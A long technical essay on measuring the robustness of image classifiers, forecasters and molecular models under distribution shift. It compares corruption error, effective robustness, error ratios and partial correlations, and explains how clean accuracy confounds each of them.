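$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

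The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of photographs with impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured pixels, but only 56.5% of photographs with altered brightness. The division does not adjust for a network's own clean accuracy, because every network's errors are divided by the same AlexNet errors.

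The relative version does adjust for it, by first subtracting each network's clean error, $E_0$:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f) - E_0(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet}) - E_0(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Gaussian noise, the grain seen in photographs shot in poor light, raises AlexNet's error by 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%, and ResNet-50's by 47.0 points, from 23.9% to about 70.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 80 because its error under noise is a fifth lower than AlexNet's, but its relative corruption error is 104 because its error increases slightly more.

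| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains from AlexNet to the ResNets were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements". They had said the same in an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), two years before Taori and colleagues made the argument for natural shifts. In an appendix, they tested whether classifiers recognise unfamiliar subtypes of a familiar thing, such as birds of a species missing from the training images. They plotted these scores against ordinary ImageNet accuracy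 and drew a trend line, and the networks hardly deviated from it.

DenseNet-121, one of the later networks in the table, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE, so higher clean accuracy cannot explain its advantage. This is the only kind of comparison in which the choice of adjustment hardly matters, because a model with lower clean accuracy and higher accuracy under corruption has lost fewer points, kept a larger share of its accuracy and multiplied its errors by less. It also has the higher ρ, as long as the baseline trend rises.

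The relative mCE gives extra weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles well. AlexNet loses only 17.2 points to JPEG compression, so a network that loses 34.4 points to it scores 200. SqueezeNet, a very small network, scores 229 on JPEG compression and 117.9 overall. Without JPEG compression, its average would be about 110.

Both measures are still in use. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) list them as basic metrics and take a low value of either to mean that a model is more robust than the baseline network.

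### One pair of models, four answers

Give models A and B new scores. Under some shift, A falls from 60% accuracy to 48%, and B falls from 90% to 75%.

| Measure | A | B | Favours | B would tie with A at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost | 12 | 15 | A | 78% |
| Shifted error divided by clean error | 1.30 | 2.50 | A | 87% |
| Share of accuracy kept | 80% | 83% | B | 72% |
| Share of the odds of a correct answer kept | 62% | 33% | A | 85% |

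The last column gives the shifted accuracy that a model exactly as robust as A would have at 90% clean accuracy, according to each measure. These values range from 72% to 87%. B's actual shifted accuracy of 75% is higher than the lowest value and lower than the other three.

Each guess is a line or curve on the graph of shifted accuracy y against clean accuracy x. If two models lose the same number of points c, then

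$$y = x - c,$$

which is a line with a slope of 1. Every extra point of clean accuracy has to bring exactly one more point under shift. If two models keep the same share r of their accuracy, then

$$y = rx,$$

a line through the origin. If their errors grow by the same factor k, then

$$1 - y = k(1 - x),$$

which is also a line through the origin, but on a graph of errors. Equal shares of the odds give a line with a slope of 1 on the logit scale that Taori and colleagues used.

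These lines give different predictions for very good and very bad models. On the error-ratio line, a model that is perfect on clean data stays perfect under any shift. On the share-of-accuracy line, the perfect model loses 20% of its accuracy, as A does. That line also assumes that a useless model scores zero. In a task with two equally common classes, a model that guesses at random scores 50% before and after the shift, so it keeps 100% of its accuracy and appears perfectly robust.

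The error ratio also has a ceiling, which depends on clean error. A's clean error is 40%, so its ratio would be only 100/40, or 2.50, even if A got every shifted image wrong. B has the same ratio, though it gets three quarters of the shifted images right.

Counting lost points has a similar problem when the shift is severe. If a corruption reduces every model's accuracy to almost zero, each model loses nearly all of its clean accuracy, so the model with the highest clean accuracy loses the most points.

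Effective robustness, ρ, replaces the guess with an estimate from other models, so we can't calculate it for A and B until we know how ordinary models perform under the same shift. The ImageNetV2 trend that Andreassen and colleagues published predicts a score of 47.1% for A, which has 60% clean accuracy, and 82.3% for B, which has 90%. A's ρ would then be +0.9 points and B's would be −7.3. On a different shift, ordinary models with those clean accuracies might score 50% and 70%. A's ρ would then be −2 and B's +5, even if both models' scores stayed the same.

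The same trend can test the simpler measures. Take two ordinary models that lie exactly on it, so neither is unusually robust.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | Points lost | Share kept | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 79% | 1.32 |
| Stronger model | 90% | 82.3% | 7.7 | 91% | 1.77 |

Points lost and share kept both make the stronger model look more robust, while the error ratio makes it look less robust. None of the three measures gives these two equally robust models the same score, so none removes the effect of clean accuracy on this test.

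The choice of measure also affects the 2019 finding that robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich's error rates imply that AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to an average of about 21% on corrupted photographs, while ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to about 39%. ResNet-50 lost slightly more points (37 against 35), and its errors grew by a larger factor (2.55 against 1.81). But it kept 51% of its accuracy while AlexNet kept only 37%, which looks like a lot of progress. Corruption cut both networks' odds of a correct answer to about a fifth. I think this similarity in odds is the best support for the 2019 finding, because a straight line on the logit scale has fitted many other shifts well. That such a line also fits this shift is still an assumption, and two networks can't test it because a line can be drawn through any two points.

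### The fallacy of the ratio standard

Statisticians knew about the problem with adjusting by ratios long before anyone tested image classifiers. In the 1940s, doctors wanted to know whether a patient's heart pumped a normal amount of blood. Larger people have larger hearts, so the doctors divided the heart's output by body weight or surface area and compared the result with a standard value. Tanner (1949) named this mistake in *Fallacy of per-weight and per-surface area standards*.

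In a companion paper on the heart, *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man*, Tanner measured 50 healthy young men. Their average weight was 70.3 kg and their average stroke volume, the blood pumped in one beat, was 102 ml. Dividing one by the other gives a standard of about 1.45 ml per kilogram. But the line that best fits the 50 men is

$$\text{stroke volume (ml)} = 0.32 \times \text{weight (kg)} + 79.5.$$

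Stroke volume rises with weight, but much less than proportionally. For a 90 kg man, the ratio standard gives a norm of about 131 ml, while the fitted line predicts 108 ml. The ratio norm is about 20% too high, so a healthy man of that weight would seem to have a weak heart. For a 55 kg man, the ratio standard gives only 80 ml when 97 ml is typical, so a failing heart could pass as normal. The two methods agree only for a man of average weight.

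The same thing happens to models if a shift adds some errors that do not depend on how good the model was. Suppose the shifted error is a fixed amount a plus b times the clean error. Dividing by the clean error gives

$$\frac{\text{shifted error}}{\text{clean error}} = b + \frac{a}{\text{clean error}}.$$

The second term grows as the clean error shrinks. If a shift adds 10 points of error to every model, a model with a clean error of 40% gets a ratio of 1.25 and one with 10% gets 2. In this case the ratio depends only on clean error, the influence it was supposed to remove.

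Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) state in *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data* that, when the numerator and denominator have a straight-line relationship, dividing removes the denominator's influence only if the line passes through the origin, meaning that the intercept a is zero. Small departures from zero can have a large effect. In one invented dataset of ten pairs, the two variables are completely uncorrelated, yet their ratio has a correlation of −0.675 with the denominator. The intercept in that dataset does not differ significantly from zero, so a researcher using a standard significance test would not have detected the problem.

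Ratios can also make two outcomes look related when they are not. In another invented example from Allison and colleagues, people who eat more fat do not eat more sugar once we allow for how much they eat in total. But if we divide both by total calories, the percentages are strongly correlated because they share a denominator. Comparing models' error ratios across several shifts carries the same risk. All of a model's ratios are divided by the same clean error, so a model with a very low clean error can look fragile on all the shifts at once, which could be mistaken for a general weakness.

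Measurement noise is another problem with the ratio of shifted to clean errors. If two classifiers each mislabel 100 of 1,000 shifted photographs, but one mislabels 10 of 1,000 clean photographs and the other 20, their ratios are 10 and 5. A difference of ten clean photographs therefore doubles the apparent damage. The noise is worst for the most accurate models, which researchers most want to compare precisely.

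Allison and colleagues recommend regression, which estimates the line from the data. They also describe how to keep the ratio by subtracting the intercept from the numerator before dividing. A straight line through the errors of the two ordinary models on the ImageNetV2 trend has an intercept of about 6 points. Subtracting 6 from each shifted error gives both models a ratio of 1.17, as it should, because they are equally robust. But this correction requires fitting a line first, and the researcher could use each model's distance from that line instead.

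Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, complained that researchers had largely ignored warnings about ratios from Tanner and from the statisticians Karl Pearson and Jerzy Neyman. He recommended keeping ratios out of regression analyses altogether.

### Change scores and regression adjustment

Subtracting the clean score instead of dividing by it avoids the fallacy but still fixes the slope, at 1. Medical researchers choose between subtraction and regression when they measure patients before and after a treatment. They can compare change scores, each patient's later reading minus the earlier one, which also assumes a slope of 1. Or they can use regression, which estimates the slope, to predict the later reading from the earlier one and then see whether treated patients do better than predicted.

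When a trial assigns treatments at random, the groups start out alike on average, so both methods estimate the same effect. Groups of published models may not start out alike, so the methods can disagree. Suppose ordinary models average 70% clean and 60% shifted accuracy, and models with some new training procedure average 80% and 70%. Both groups lose 10 points, so the change scores show no effect. If the trend among ordinary models has a slope of 0.8, the expected shifted accuracy at 80% clean accuracy is 68%, and the procedure adds 2 points. If the slope is 1.2, the expected shifted accuracy is 72%, and the procedure lowers it by 2 points.

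Estimating the slope is usually better than assuming it, but random error in the clean scores flattens the fitted line. If half of the variation in measured clean accuracy is noise, a true slope of 1 will come out at about 0.5, and accurate models will appear to beat the trend. This effect is small for the standard ImageNet models, whose clean accuracies span 28 points, but it could be large for ten similar models scored on a small test set.

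### Partial correlations

Sometimes the question is about a property that varies across many models, such as their size. Larger models tend to do better under shift, but they also tend to have higher clean accuracy. A partial correlation asks whether size and shifted accuracy are still related after we remove the linear effect of clean accuracy from both. If r with two subscripts is the ordinary correlation between two of size (s), shifted accuracy (y) and clean accuracy (x), then

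$$r_{sy\cdot x} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sx}\,r_{xy}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sx}^2)(1-r_{xy}^2)}}.$$

Suppose model size has a correlation of 0.80 with both clean and shifted accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, is then about 0.21. If the correlation between size and shifted accuracy were 0.72 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be −0.21. When clean accuracy nearly determines shifted accuracy, little variation remains for size to explain, so small errors in the correlations can reverse the sign of the result.

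Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used this method on a new set of shifts. They had an image generator produce pictures of objects from 100 ImageNet classes and gradually add one of 14 changes, such as heavy snow, fog or a cartoon style. They then tested more than 40 classifiers on these images. In the DeiT3 family, models range from 22 million to 632 million parameters (the numbers a network learns). From the smallest model to the largest, relative corruption error, on a scale where AlexNet scores 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.58, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.3% to 85.1%.

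The partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358. Dünkel and colleagues concluded that higher clean accuracy, not the extra parameters, explains the larger models' gains. This is plausible, since Miller and colleagues had earlier found that changing a network's size moves it along the line. But the evidence is weak, because the DeiT3 family has only five models. With five points, a partial correlation has to be beyond about ±0.95 to be statistically significant. Combining results from the 14 shifts adds points, but they come from the same five models. Even the sign is uncertain, because the accuracies that Dünkel and colleagues list for the five models, averaged over the severity levels, give a positive partial correlation with size.

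Even a solid result would not show that size is irrelevant, because clean accuracy may be the mediator of its effect.

In CNS-Bench, two adjustments also rank a pair of real models in opposite orders. By relative corruption error, a DeiT3 model (0.61) is more robust than ConvNeXt (0.69), a modern network of similar size, but ConvNeXt did better after Dünkel and colleagues subtracted a fitted linear trend. The choice of clean test set probably explains part of the difference. The two models score almost the same on real ImageNet photographs, at 83.7% and 83.8%, but ConvNeXt is about two points better on the generated pictures before any shift. Relative corruption error subtracts that advantage, while the trend line appears to use accuracy on the real photographs and so leaves it in.

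*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a study of language models from December 2025, uses partial correlation to compare test sets with each other. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on a few dozen examples of one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on data like the training examples and on seven unfamiliar test sets. For each unfamiliar set, they fitted a curve that predicts a model's score on that set from its score on familiar data, and kept the residuals, the amounts by which the model beat or missed the prediction. They then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one unfamiliar set also tended to beat it on another.

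The partial correlations between test sets showed no general pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations consistently stronger. Using straight lines instead of flexible curves changed little, so the result does not seem to depend on the shape of the adjustment. A high score on one test set can therefore be a poor guide to performance on another. After training on one set of sentence pairs, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a similar collection but 49.7% on a set of deliberately confusing paraphrases, where guessing would score 50%.

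These residuals resemble ρ, but each is measured against the same model at other points in training rather than against other models. Differences in size or design therefore can't explain them, but a model that was equally fragile throughout training would have residuals near zero at every point.

### Assumptions and failure cases

| Measure | What it assumes about equally robust models | When it misleads |
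|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy or mCE alone | They score the same under shift, whatever their clean accuracy | Whenever better models do better on everything |
| Points lost, relative mCE | Each extra point of clean accuracy brings one more point under shift | The trend is steeper or flatter than that, or the shift pushes all scores towards zero |
| Share of accuracy kept | Shifted accuracy is proportional to clean accuracy | Guessing earns a substantial score, or the trend misses the origin |
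| Error ratio | Shifted error is proportional to clean error | The shift adds a fixed amount of error, or the clean error is close to zero |
| Effective robustness (ρ) | They lie equally far above or below the trend of ordinary models | The ordinary models are few or unrepresentative, or the curve fits badly |
| Partial correlation | Clean accuracy has a linear effect across the whole set of models | The set is small, the relationship curves, or the property under study works by raising clean accuracy |

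## Does the same confound arise in regression and forecasting?

The same confound arises in regression and forecasting under input faults. A forecaster's clean squared error is one of three terms in its squared error under a fault, so a forecaster can do better under the fault just because its clean error is lower. Dividing by clean error does not solve the problem, and it can favour a forecaster that ignores its sensors. The same algebra does not apply to natural shifts, where the link between clean and shifted error varies widely between tasks.

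### Three parts of the error under a fault

Let f be a forecaster, X the correct readings, X′ the faulty readings and Y the value that f has to predict. The fault leaves Y alone, so the error under the fault is the error that f would have made anyway plus the change in its output:

$$f(X') - Y = \big[f(X) - Y\big] + \big[f(X') - f(X)\big].$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over many occasions (written E) gives

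$$\underbrace{E[(f(X')-Y)^2]}_{\text{fault-time error}} = \underbrace{E[(f(X)-Y)^2]}_{\text{clean error}} + \underbrace{2E[(f(X)-Y)(f(X')-f(X))]}_{\text{cross term}} + \underbrace{E[(f(X')-f(X))^2]}_{\text{change in output}}.$$

This holds for any forecaster and any input fault, provided the clean and faulty readings have the same target, as they do in the benchmark from Windmann and colleagues.

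The last term measures sensitivity alone. It does not involve Y, so an engineer could calculate it without knowing the right answers.

The cross term depends on whether the fault pushes predictions further in the direction they were already wrong. Suppose a forecast is 2 degrees too high and a fault raises it by 1 more. The squared error rises from 4 to 9. The squared change in output accounts for 1 of that increase, and the cross term accounts for the other 4. If the fault lowers the forecast by 1 instead, the squared error falls to 1, because the cross term is now −4.

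Over many occasions, these effects cancel exactly under two conditions. First, f must be the conditional mean, the average value of Y across all occasions with the same readings, so that its errors average to zero for any given readings. Second, the fault must depend only on X and on noise unrelated to Y, so that the fault gives no extra information about whether the forecast was too high or too low.

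Real forecasters only approximate the conditional mean. Suppose one predicts 1 degree too low on average, and a drifting thermometer raises its output by 1 degree every time. The change in output adds 1 to the mean squared error, but the cross term subtracts 2, so the error is 1 lower with the drifting thermometer than with a working one. If the drift lowered the output by 1 degree instead, the error would rise by 3. The second condition can fail too, for example if ice blocks a wind sensor in the same weather that cuts a turbine's power output.

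When the cross term is zero, squared error under a fault equals clean squared error plus the squared change in output. Suppose two programs forecast the temperature, and noise in the thermometer changes their outputs by the same amount, adding 0.5 to each one's squared error. The first has a clean error of 0.5. The second also uses a barometer, which still works, and has a clean error of 0.2. Their errors under the fault are 1.0 and 0.7. The second program's error is 0.3 lower, but it was already 0.3 lower on clean data, and both programs are equally sensitive to the thermometer noise. This is the confound that Taori et al. described, in squared error instead of accuracy.

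The degradation ratio D, fault-time error divided by clean error, does not recognise that the two programs are equally sensitive. It is 2.0 for the first and 3.5 for the second, so adding a working barometer seems to have made the forecaster much more fragile. The reason is clear if we write the ratio as

$$D = 1 + \frac{\text{fault-time error} - \text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}}.$$

The numerator of the fraction, the error increment, is 0.5 for both programs, but the second program's clean error is smaller.

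### A forecaster with one sensor

The barometer example kept sensitivity fixed, but in practice forecasters also differ in how heavily they rely on the faulty sensor. A linear example shows the effect. Let the target be Y = X + noise, where X has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.2. The forecaster predicts wX, where the weight w is its sensitivity to the sensor. The fault adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance 0.5 to X.

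On clean data the forecaster misses by (w − 1)X minus the target noise, so its clean error is

$$0.2 + (1-w)^2.$$

The fault changes its output by w times the sensor noise, which adds 0.5w². The cross term is zero for every w, because the sensor noise averages to zero and is unrelated to everything else. The fault-time error is therefore

$$0.2 + (1-w)^2 + 0.5w^2.$$

| Weight w | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increment | Ratio D |
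|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.0 |

The forecaster with w = 0 predicts zero whatever the sensor reads, so it is as useless as the bird app that answers "sparrow" to every photograph. It has the highest error both with and without the fault, yet it also has the best ratio and the best increment. The forecaster with w = 2/3 has the lowest error under the fault, so it is the best choice for anyone who expects the fault all the time. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 improves the ratio from 3.5 to 1.3, partly because the clean error more than doubles.

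Modestly reducing the weight does protect against noisy inputs. Miller and colleagues found something similar for classifiers. In their model, which adds equal noise to unequal features, ridge regularisation (a training penalty that keeps weights small) improves robustness.

The example also shows a limit of the confounding argument. A forecaster with w = 4/3, which overreacts to its sensor, has the same clean error as one with w = 2/3 (0.31), but its fault-time error is 1.20 instead of 0.53. Clean error is always part of fault-time error, but it predicts fault-time error well only across forecasters that rely on the faulty sensor to a similar degree. This condition holds for the two programs with the same thermometer but may not hold for a collection of very different forecasters.

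If the sensor gets stuck at its average reading of 0, every forecaster in the table predicts 0 and has a fault-time error of 1.20, so better clean performance doesn't help against this fault. The cross term is 2w(1 − w), which is zero for the conditional mean (w = 1) but 0.5 for the forecaster with w = 0.5. The ratios are 6.0, 3.9, 2.7 and 1.0. Since the numerator is the same for every forecaster, the ratios differ only because of clean error, and the forecaster with the lowest clean error has the highest ratio.

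### Noise that no forecaster can remove

Even the perfect forecaster in the example has a clean error of 0.2, because the readings contain no information about the target noise. This irreducible error is part of both the clean error and the error under faults, so it cancels when we take their difference but not when we take their ratio.

If the target noise had a variance of 1.0 instead of 0.2, the forecaster with w = 1 would have a clean error of 1.0 and a fault-time error of 1.5. Its ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.5, although the forecaster, the fault and the change in output would be the same. A noisier instrument for recording the target would have this effect, as would a longer forecasting horizon that made the target less predictable. A difference in ratio between two datasets may therefore reflect only how predictable their targets are. Averaging ratios over datasets gives the most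 influence to the most predictable target.

Irreducible noise can even change which of two forecasters has the lower ratio of faulted to clean error on the same data. Suppose P's clean error is 0.05 above the minimum set by the noise and a fault adds 0.20, while Q's clean error is 0.20 above the minimum and the fault adds 0.40. If the target has no noise, the ratios are 5.0 for P and 3.0 for Q, so Q looks more robust. With a noise variance of 1.0, the ratios are 1.19 for P and 1.33 for Q, so P looks more robust.

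### Natural shifts have no clean twin

The decomposition requires each example twice, once with correct readings and once with faulty ones, and a natural shift does not provide such pairs. If a forecaster trained on one city's air is tested on another's, no reading in the second city has a counterpart in the first. The relation between readings and target may also change, for instance because the second city has different industries, and then even a perfect forecaster for the first city would be wrong in the second.

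The second city's air may also be harder to predict. Koh and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. A model trained in Europe might do badly in such a region, but so might a model trained in that region, and only the difference between the two is due to the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test examples fixed and change the training data. The usual comparison, which keeps the model and changes the test set, mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new examples.

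### What theory predicts for squared error

In some simple settings, clean and shifted squared errors fall exactly on a line. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that only the output layer learns. The shift changes how the inputs vary but not how the target depends on them. With very many inputs and training examples, more hidden units than examples, and no penalty on the weights, they proved that

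$$\text{shifted error} = E_0 + b \times \text{clean error}$$

for networks of every size, where E₀ and b depend on the shift. If the inputs keep the same overall scale, the slope b is at least 1 for a "hard" shift, which moves variation towards directions in which the training inputs varied little. With fewer hidden units than training examples, the relation is clearly curved.

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, proved a similar result for linear models trained with a ridge penalty. It covers models that differ in the amount of training data, the strength of the penalty or the loss function used in training. With the settings of their main simulation, their formula becomes

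$$\text{shifted error} = 1.56 \times \text{clean error} + 0.20.$$

The intercept of 0.20 arises because some of the shifted inputs vary in directions that never occurred in training. Because of this intercept, the ratio differs between models on the line. It is 3.6 for a model with a clean error of 0.1 and 2.0 for one with a clean error of 0.5. If the shift brought no new directions, the intercept would be zero and the ratio would be 1.56 for every model.

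Even that case depends on leaving out the irreducible noise, as both of these theories do. If we add the noise variance s to both errors, the slope b stays the same but the intercept changes by s(1 − b), so a line that went through the origin no longer does unless its slope is 1.

There is also a theoretical reason not to carry results over from classification. LeJeune and colleagues show that, for squared error, a single increasing relation between clean and shifted error exists only if the shift is "task-independent", meaning that it does not disproportionately affect the inputs that matter most or least for the target. A heatwave probably violates this condition for a forecaster of electricity demand, because demand depends heavily on temperature. Two forecasters with equal clean error could then have different shifted errors. For classification error, the relation still holds under such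 shifts. In the same setting, the logistic and hinge losses, two other common measures of a classifier's performance, have no such relation even under a task-independent shift, so whether a trend exists can depend on the choice of score.

### Evidence from images

Earlier studies often scored models with numerical outputs by counting successes, as Miller and colleagues did for estimating the pose of household objects. LeJeune and colleagues instead measured the squared error in where object detectors placed the corners of boxes around objects. The detectors came from six families and were all trained on a photograph collection called COCO. Every detector did worse on another collection, VOC, and errors on the two collections were approximately linearly related. This is the closest regression counterpart to the results for ImageNetV2, but it covers only one task and one pair of datasets.

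PovertyMap, a task in the WILDS collection, is a more demanding test of regression under natural shift. A model predicts an index of household assets from a satellite image of a village in one of 23 African countries, and the test villages are in countries absent from its training data. The score is the lower of two correlations (r) between predicted and actual wealth, one for urban villages and one for rural villages. Koh and colleagues measured 0.60 for models trained on some data from the test countries and 0.45 for models trained on none. Both were tested on the same population of villages, so harder villages do not explain the drop.

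It is much less clear whether models with better clean scores also do better in new countries. Koh and colleagues compared four training methods, which scored 0.45, 0.44, 0.43 and 0.39 in the new countries. With standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07, those scores are too close to reveal a trend. Miller and colleagues tabulate trends for ten pairs of datasets, but PovertyMap is not among them. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports an r of 0.868 in familiar countries and 0.830 in ten new ones, but for only one network.

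The correlation also hides some errors. If a model overestimates the wealth of every village in a new country by the same amount, its squared error rises but r does not change. A strong trend in r would therefore not guarantee one in squared error. Methods for regression have also developed slowly. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) notes that most techniques for learning from unlabelled examples are for classification.

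### Evidence from molecules and proteins

Chemists often test models on molecules whose scaffold, or central framework of atoms, does not occur in the training data. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) compared three sets of inputs on three datasets, using both a random test set and one with new scaffolds. The first set was fingerprints, which record the chemical fragments in a molecule. The second was average measures of the molecule's three-dimensional shape, and the third combined fingerprints with fuller shape measures. On each dataset, the three sets of inputs ranked in the same order on both test sets.

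The study reports root-mean-square errors (RMSE), the square roots of the MSE. Squaring them for FreeSolv, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in water, gives a real example of the problem with ratios:

| Inputs | Clean error | Shifted error | Increment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 2.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Fingerprints and shape | 4.0 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Average shape only | 9.1 | 15.5 | 6.4 | 1.7 |

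The new scaffolds added roughly the same squared error to each model, so the ratio mostly reflects clean error. The least accurate inputs also have the lowest ratio on the other two datasets. Each row of the table averages only three training runs. Three sets of inputs are too few to establish a trend, but enough to show that the ratio can be misleading on real data.

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *BOOM* by holding out the molecules with the rarest values of the property to be predicted, mostly very high or very low ones, so that models had to extrapolate. Across more than 150 combinations of model and task, strong performance on clean data did not necessarily come with strong performance on shifted data. Even the best model's error was on average three times as high on the held-out molecules as on clean data. Many models identified these molecules as unusual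 but did not predict values beyond the range in their training data.

Pretraining can lower clean error without lowering error under shift. Three of the models were pretrained on large collections of molecules written as text. Their average clean RMSE was 31%, 35% and 12% lower than that of versions without pretraining, but their shifted RMSE hardly changed. The model with the 35% drop became better on familiar molecules and no worse on extreme ones, as measured by RMSE. But its ratio of shifted to clean error would rise by about half because the denominator fell, which would make the model look much more fragile.

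Better clean performance usually did go with better shifted performance when Antoniuk and colleagues averaged errors over groups of models. The groups were models that represent a molecule as a 3D structure, as a graph of atoms and bonds, or as text. For most properties, the three groups rank in the same order on both test sets. For the gap between two electronic energy levels, for example, 3D models have the lowest error on both and text models the highest. Yet 3D models also have the highest ratio of shifted to clean RMSE for this property, at 5.7, compared with 4.6 for graph models and 3.1 for text models.

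Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, provide the most direct evidence on trends across models. They repeatedly trained 48 versions of a simple network, varying its size and training settings, then compared how the versions ranked by clean error and by shifted error.

| Task | Rank correlation between clean and shifted error |
|---|---|
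| Properties of molecules, under random, scaffold and other splits | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cells to unfamiliar drugs | 0.19 |
| Amylase, an enzyme, under a position-based shift | 0.01 |
| Hydrophobic Core, a set of protein variants fitter than any in training | −0.10 |

Choosing the network with the lowest clean error is a reasonable strategy for molecules, but for the proteins it is no better than picking at random, judging by the order of the errors. On Hydrophobic Core, the networks that did best under the shift were four times as wide as those with the lowest clean error and were trained with about twice the learning rate. The 48 versions share one basic design, so a more varied collection of models might show a stronger trend.

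In the amylase task, some networks collapsed during training and gave nearly the same answer for every protein, making them a real counterpart to the forecaster that always predicts zero. They did badly on clean data but well under the shift, where in 18 of 20 repetitions none of the properly working networks did better than predicting the average of the training targets. The rank correlation was −0.75 with the collapsed networks included and about zero without them. The collapsed networks' low squared error would not help a biologist find the best variant, because a constant prediction cannot rank variants.

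### What changes when error has no upper limit

The logit and probit scales do not apply to squared error, and one failed model can dominate a fitted trend. Suppose five forecasters have clean errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 and shifted errors of 0.50, 0.60, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50. The R² of a straight line through them is zero. Adding a sixth forecaster with errors of 5 and 6 raises it to 0.998, although clean error still does not predict the order of the first five. The rank correlation for all six is only 0.44. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy under shift, found high R² values that were due to a few outliers and therefore prefers rank correlation.

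Logarithms reduce the influence of such outliers. On a log–log plot, a line with a slope of 1 means every model has the same error ratio. Irreducible noise still bends the trend there, because it keeps the best models' errors from approaching zero.

Squared error also depends on units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both the MSE and the increment by 3.24 but does not change the ratio. This is an advantage of the ratio, although dividing by the variance of the clean target also removes the units, and that variance is the same for every model.

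Researchers often do this by reporting the R² of a model's predictions, which is 1 minus the ratio of MSE to the variance of the targets. Under an input fault the targets stay the same, so R² ranks models as MSE does. Under a natural shift the variance can change, and R² may rise while predictions get worse. Suppose a model has an MSE of 0.5 on ordinary targets with a variance of 1, giving an R² of 0.5. On a shifted test set, half the targets cluster around −3 and half around 3, with a variance of 0.25 within each cluster, and the MSE doubles to 1. The overall variance is 9.25, so R² rises to 0.89. Within each cluster, R² is −3, because the MSE is four times what predicting the cluster's average would give. Antoniuk and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating R² separately for the high and low extremes and averaging the two.

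There is even less evidence on forecasting under natural shift. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tests climate emulators, fast models that imitate slower climate simulations. Errors tended to grow by a larger factor when the inputs were further from the training data, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.57 depending on the region, season and physical process. We cannot tell from this result whether emulators with lower clean error also have lower error under shift. The studies of detectors, villages, molecules and proteins do not involve time series.

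## What do sensor-fault tests of forecasting models show?

Forecasting models with lower clean error often have lower error under sensor faults too, so the confound that Taori et al. described for image classifiers also appears in forecasting benchmarks. It is strongest when the faults are mild. Dividing error under faults by clean error does not remove the confound, and often makes models with higher clean error look more robust. Some large differences in sensitivity to faults remain that clean error cannot explain.

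### How SensorFault-Bench works

In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues divide a model's error under faults by its clean error. The benchmark has four datasets. In two of them, from a Beijing air-quality station and the Penmanshiel wind turbine, the model predicts one quantity over the next six hours. In the other two, ETTh1 and Traffic, it predicts every channel for the next 96 hours. ETTh1 has seven channels from an electricity transformer, and Traffic has 862, each recording how busy the road is at one point on the freeways around San Francisco.

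Each channel is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in the training period. The eight faults alter only the 96 hours of readings that the model receives.

| Fault | Effect on an affected channel at full severity |
|---|---|
| Drift | Every reading is 0.75 standard deviations too high |
| Attenuation | Readings shrink to a quarter of their distance from the channel's average |
| Noise | Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
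| Spike | One reading jumps by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Half the window runs five times too slowly |
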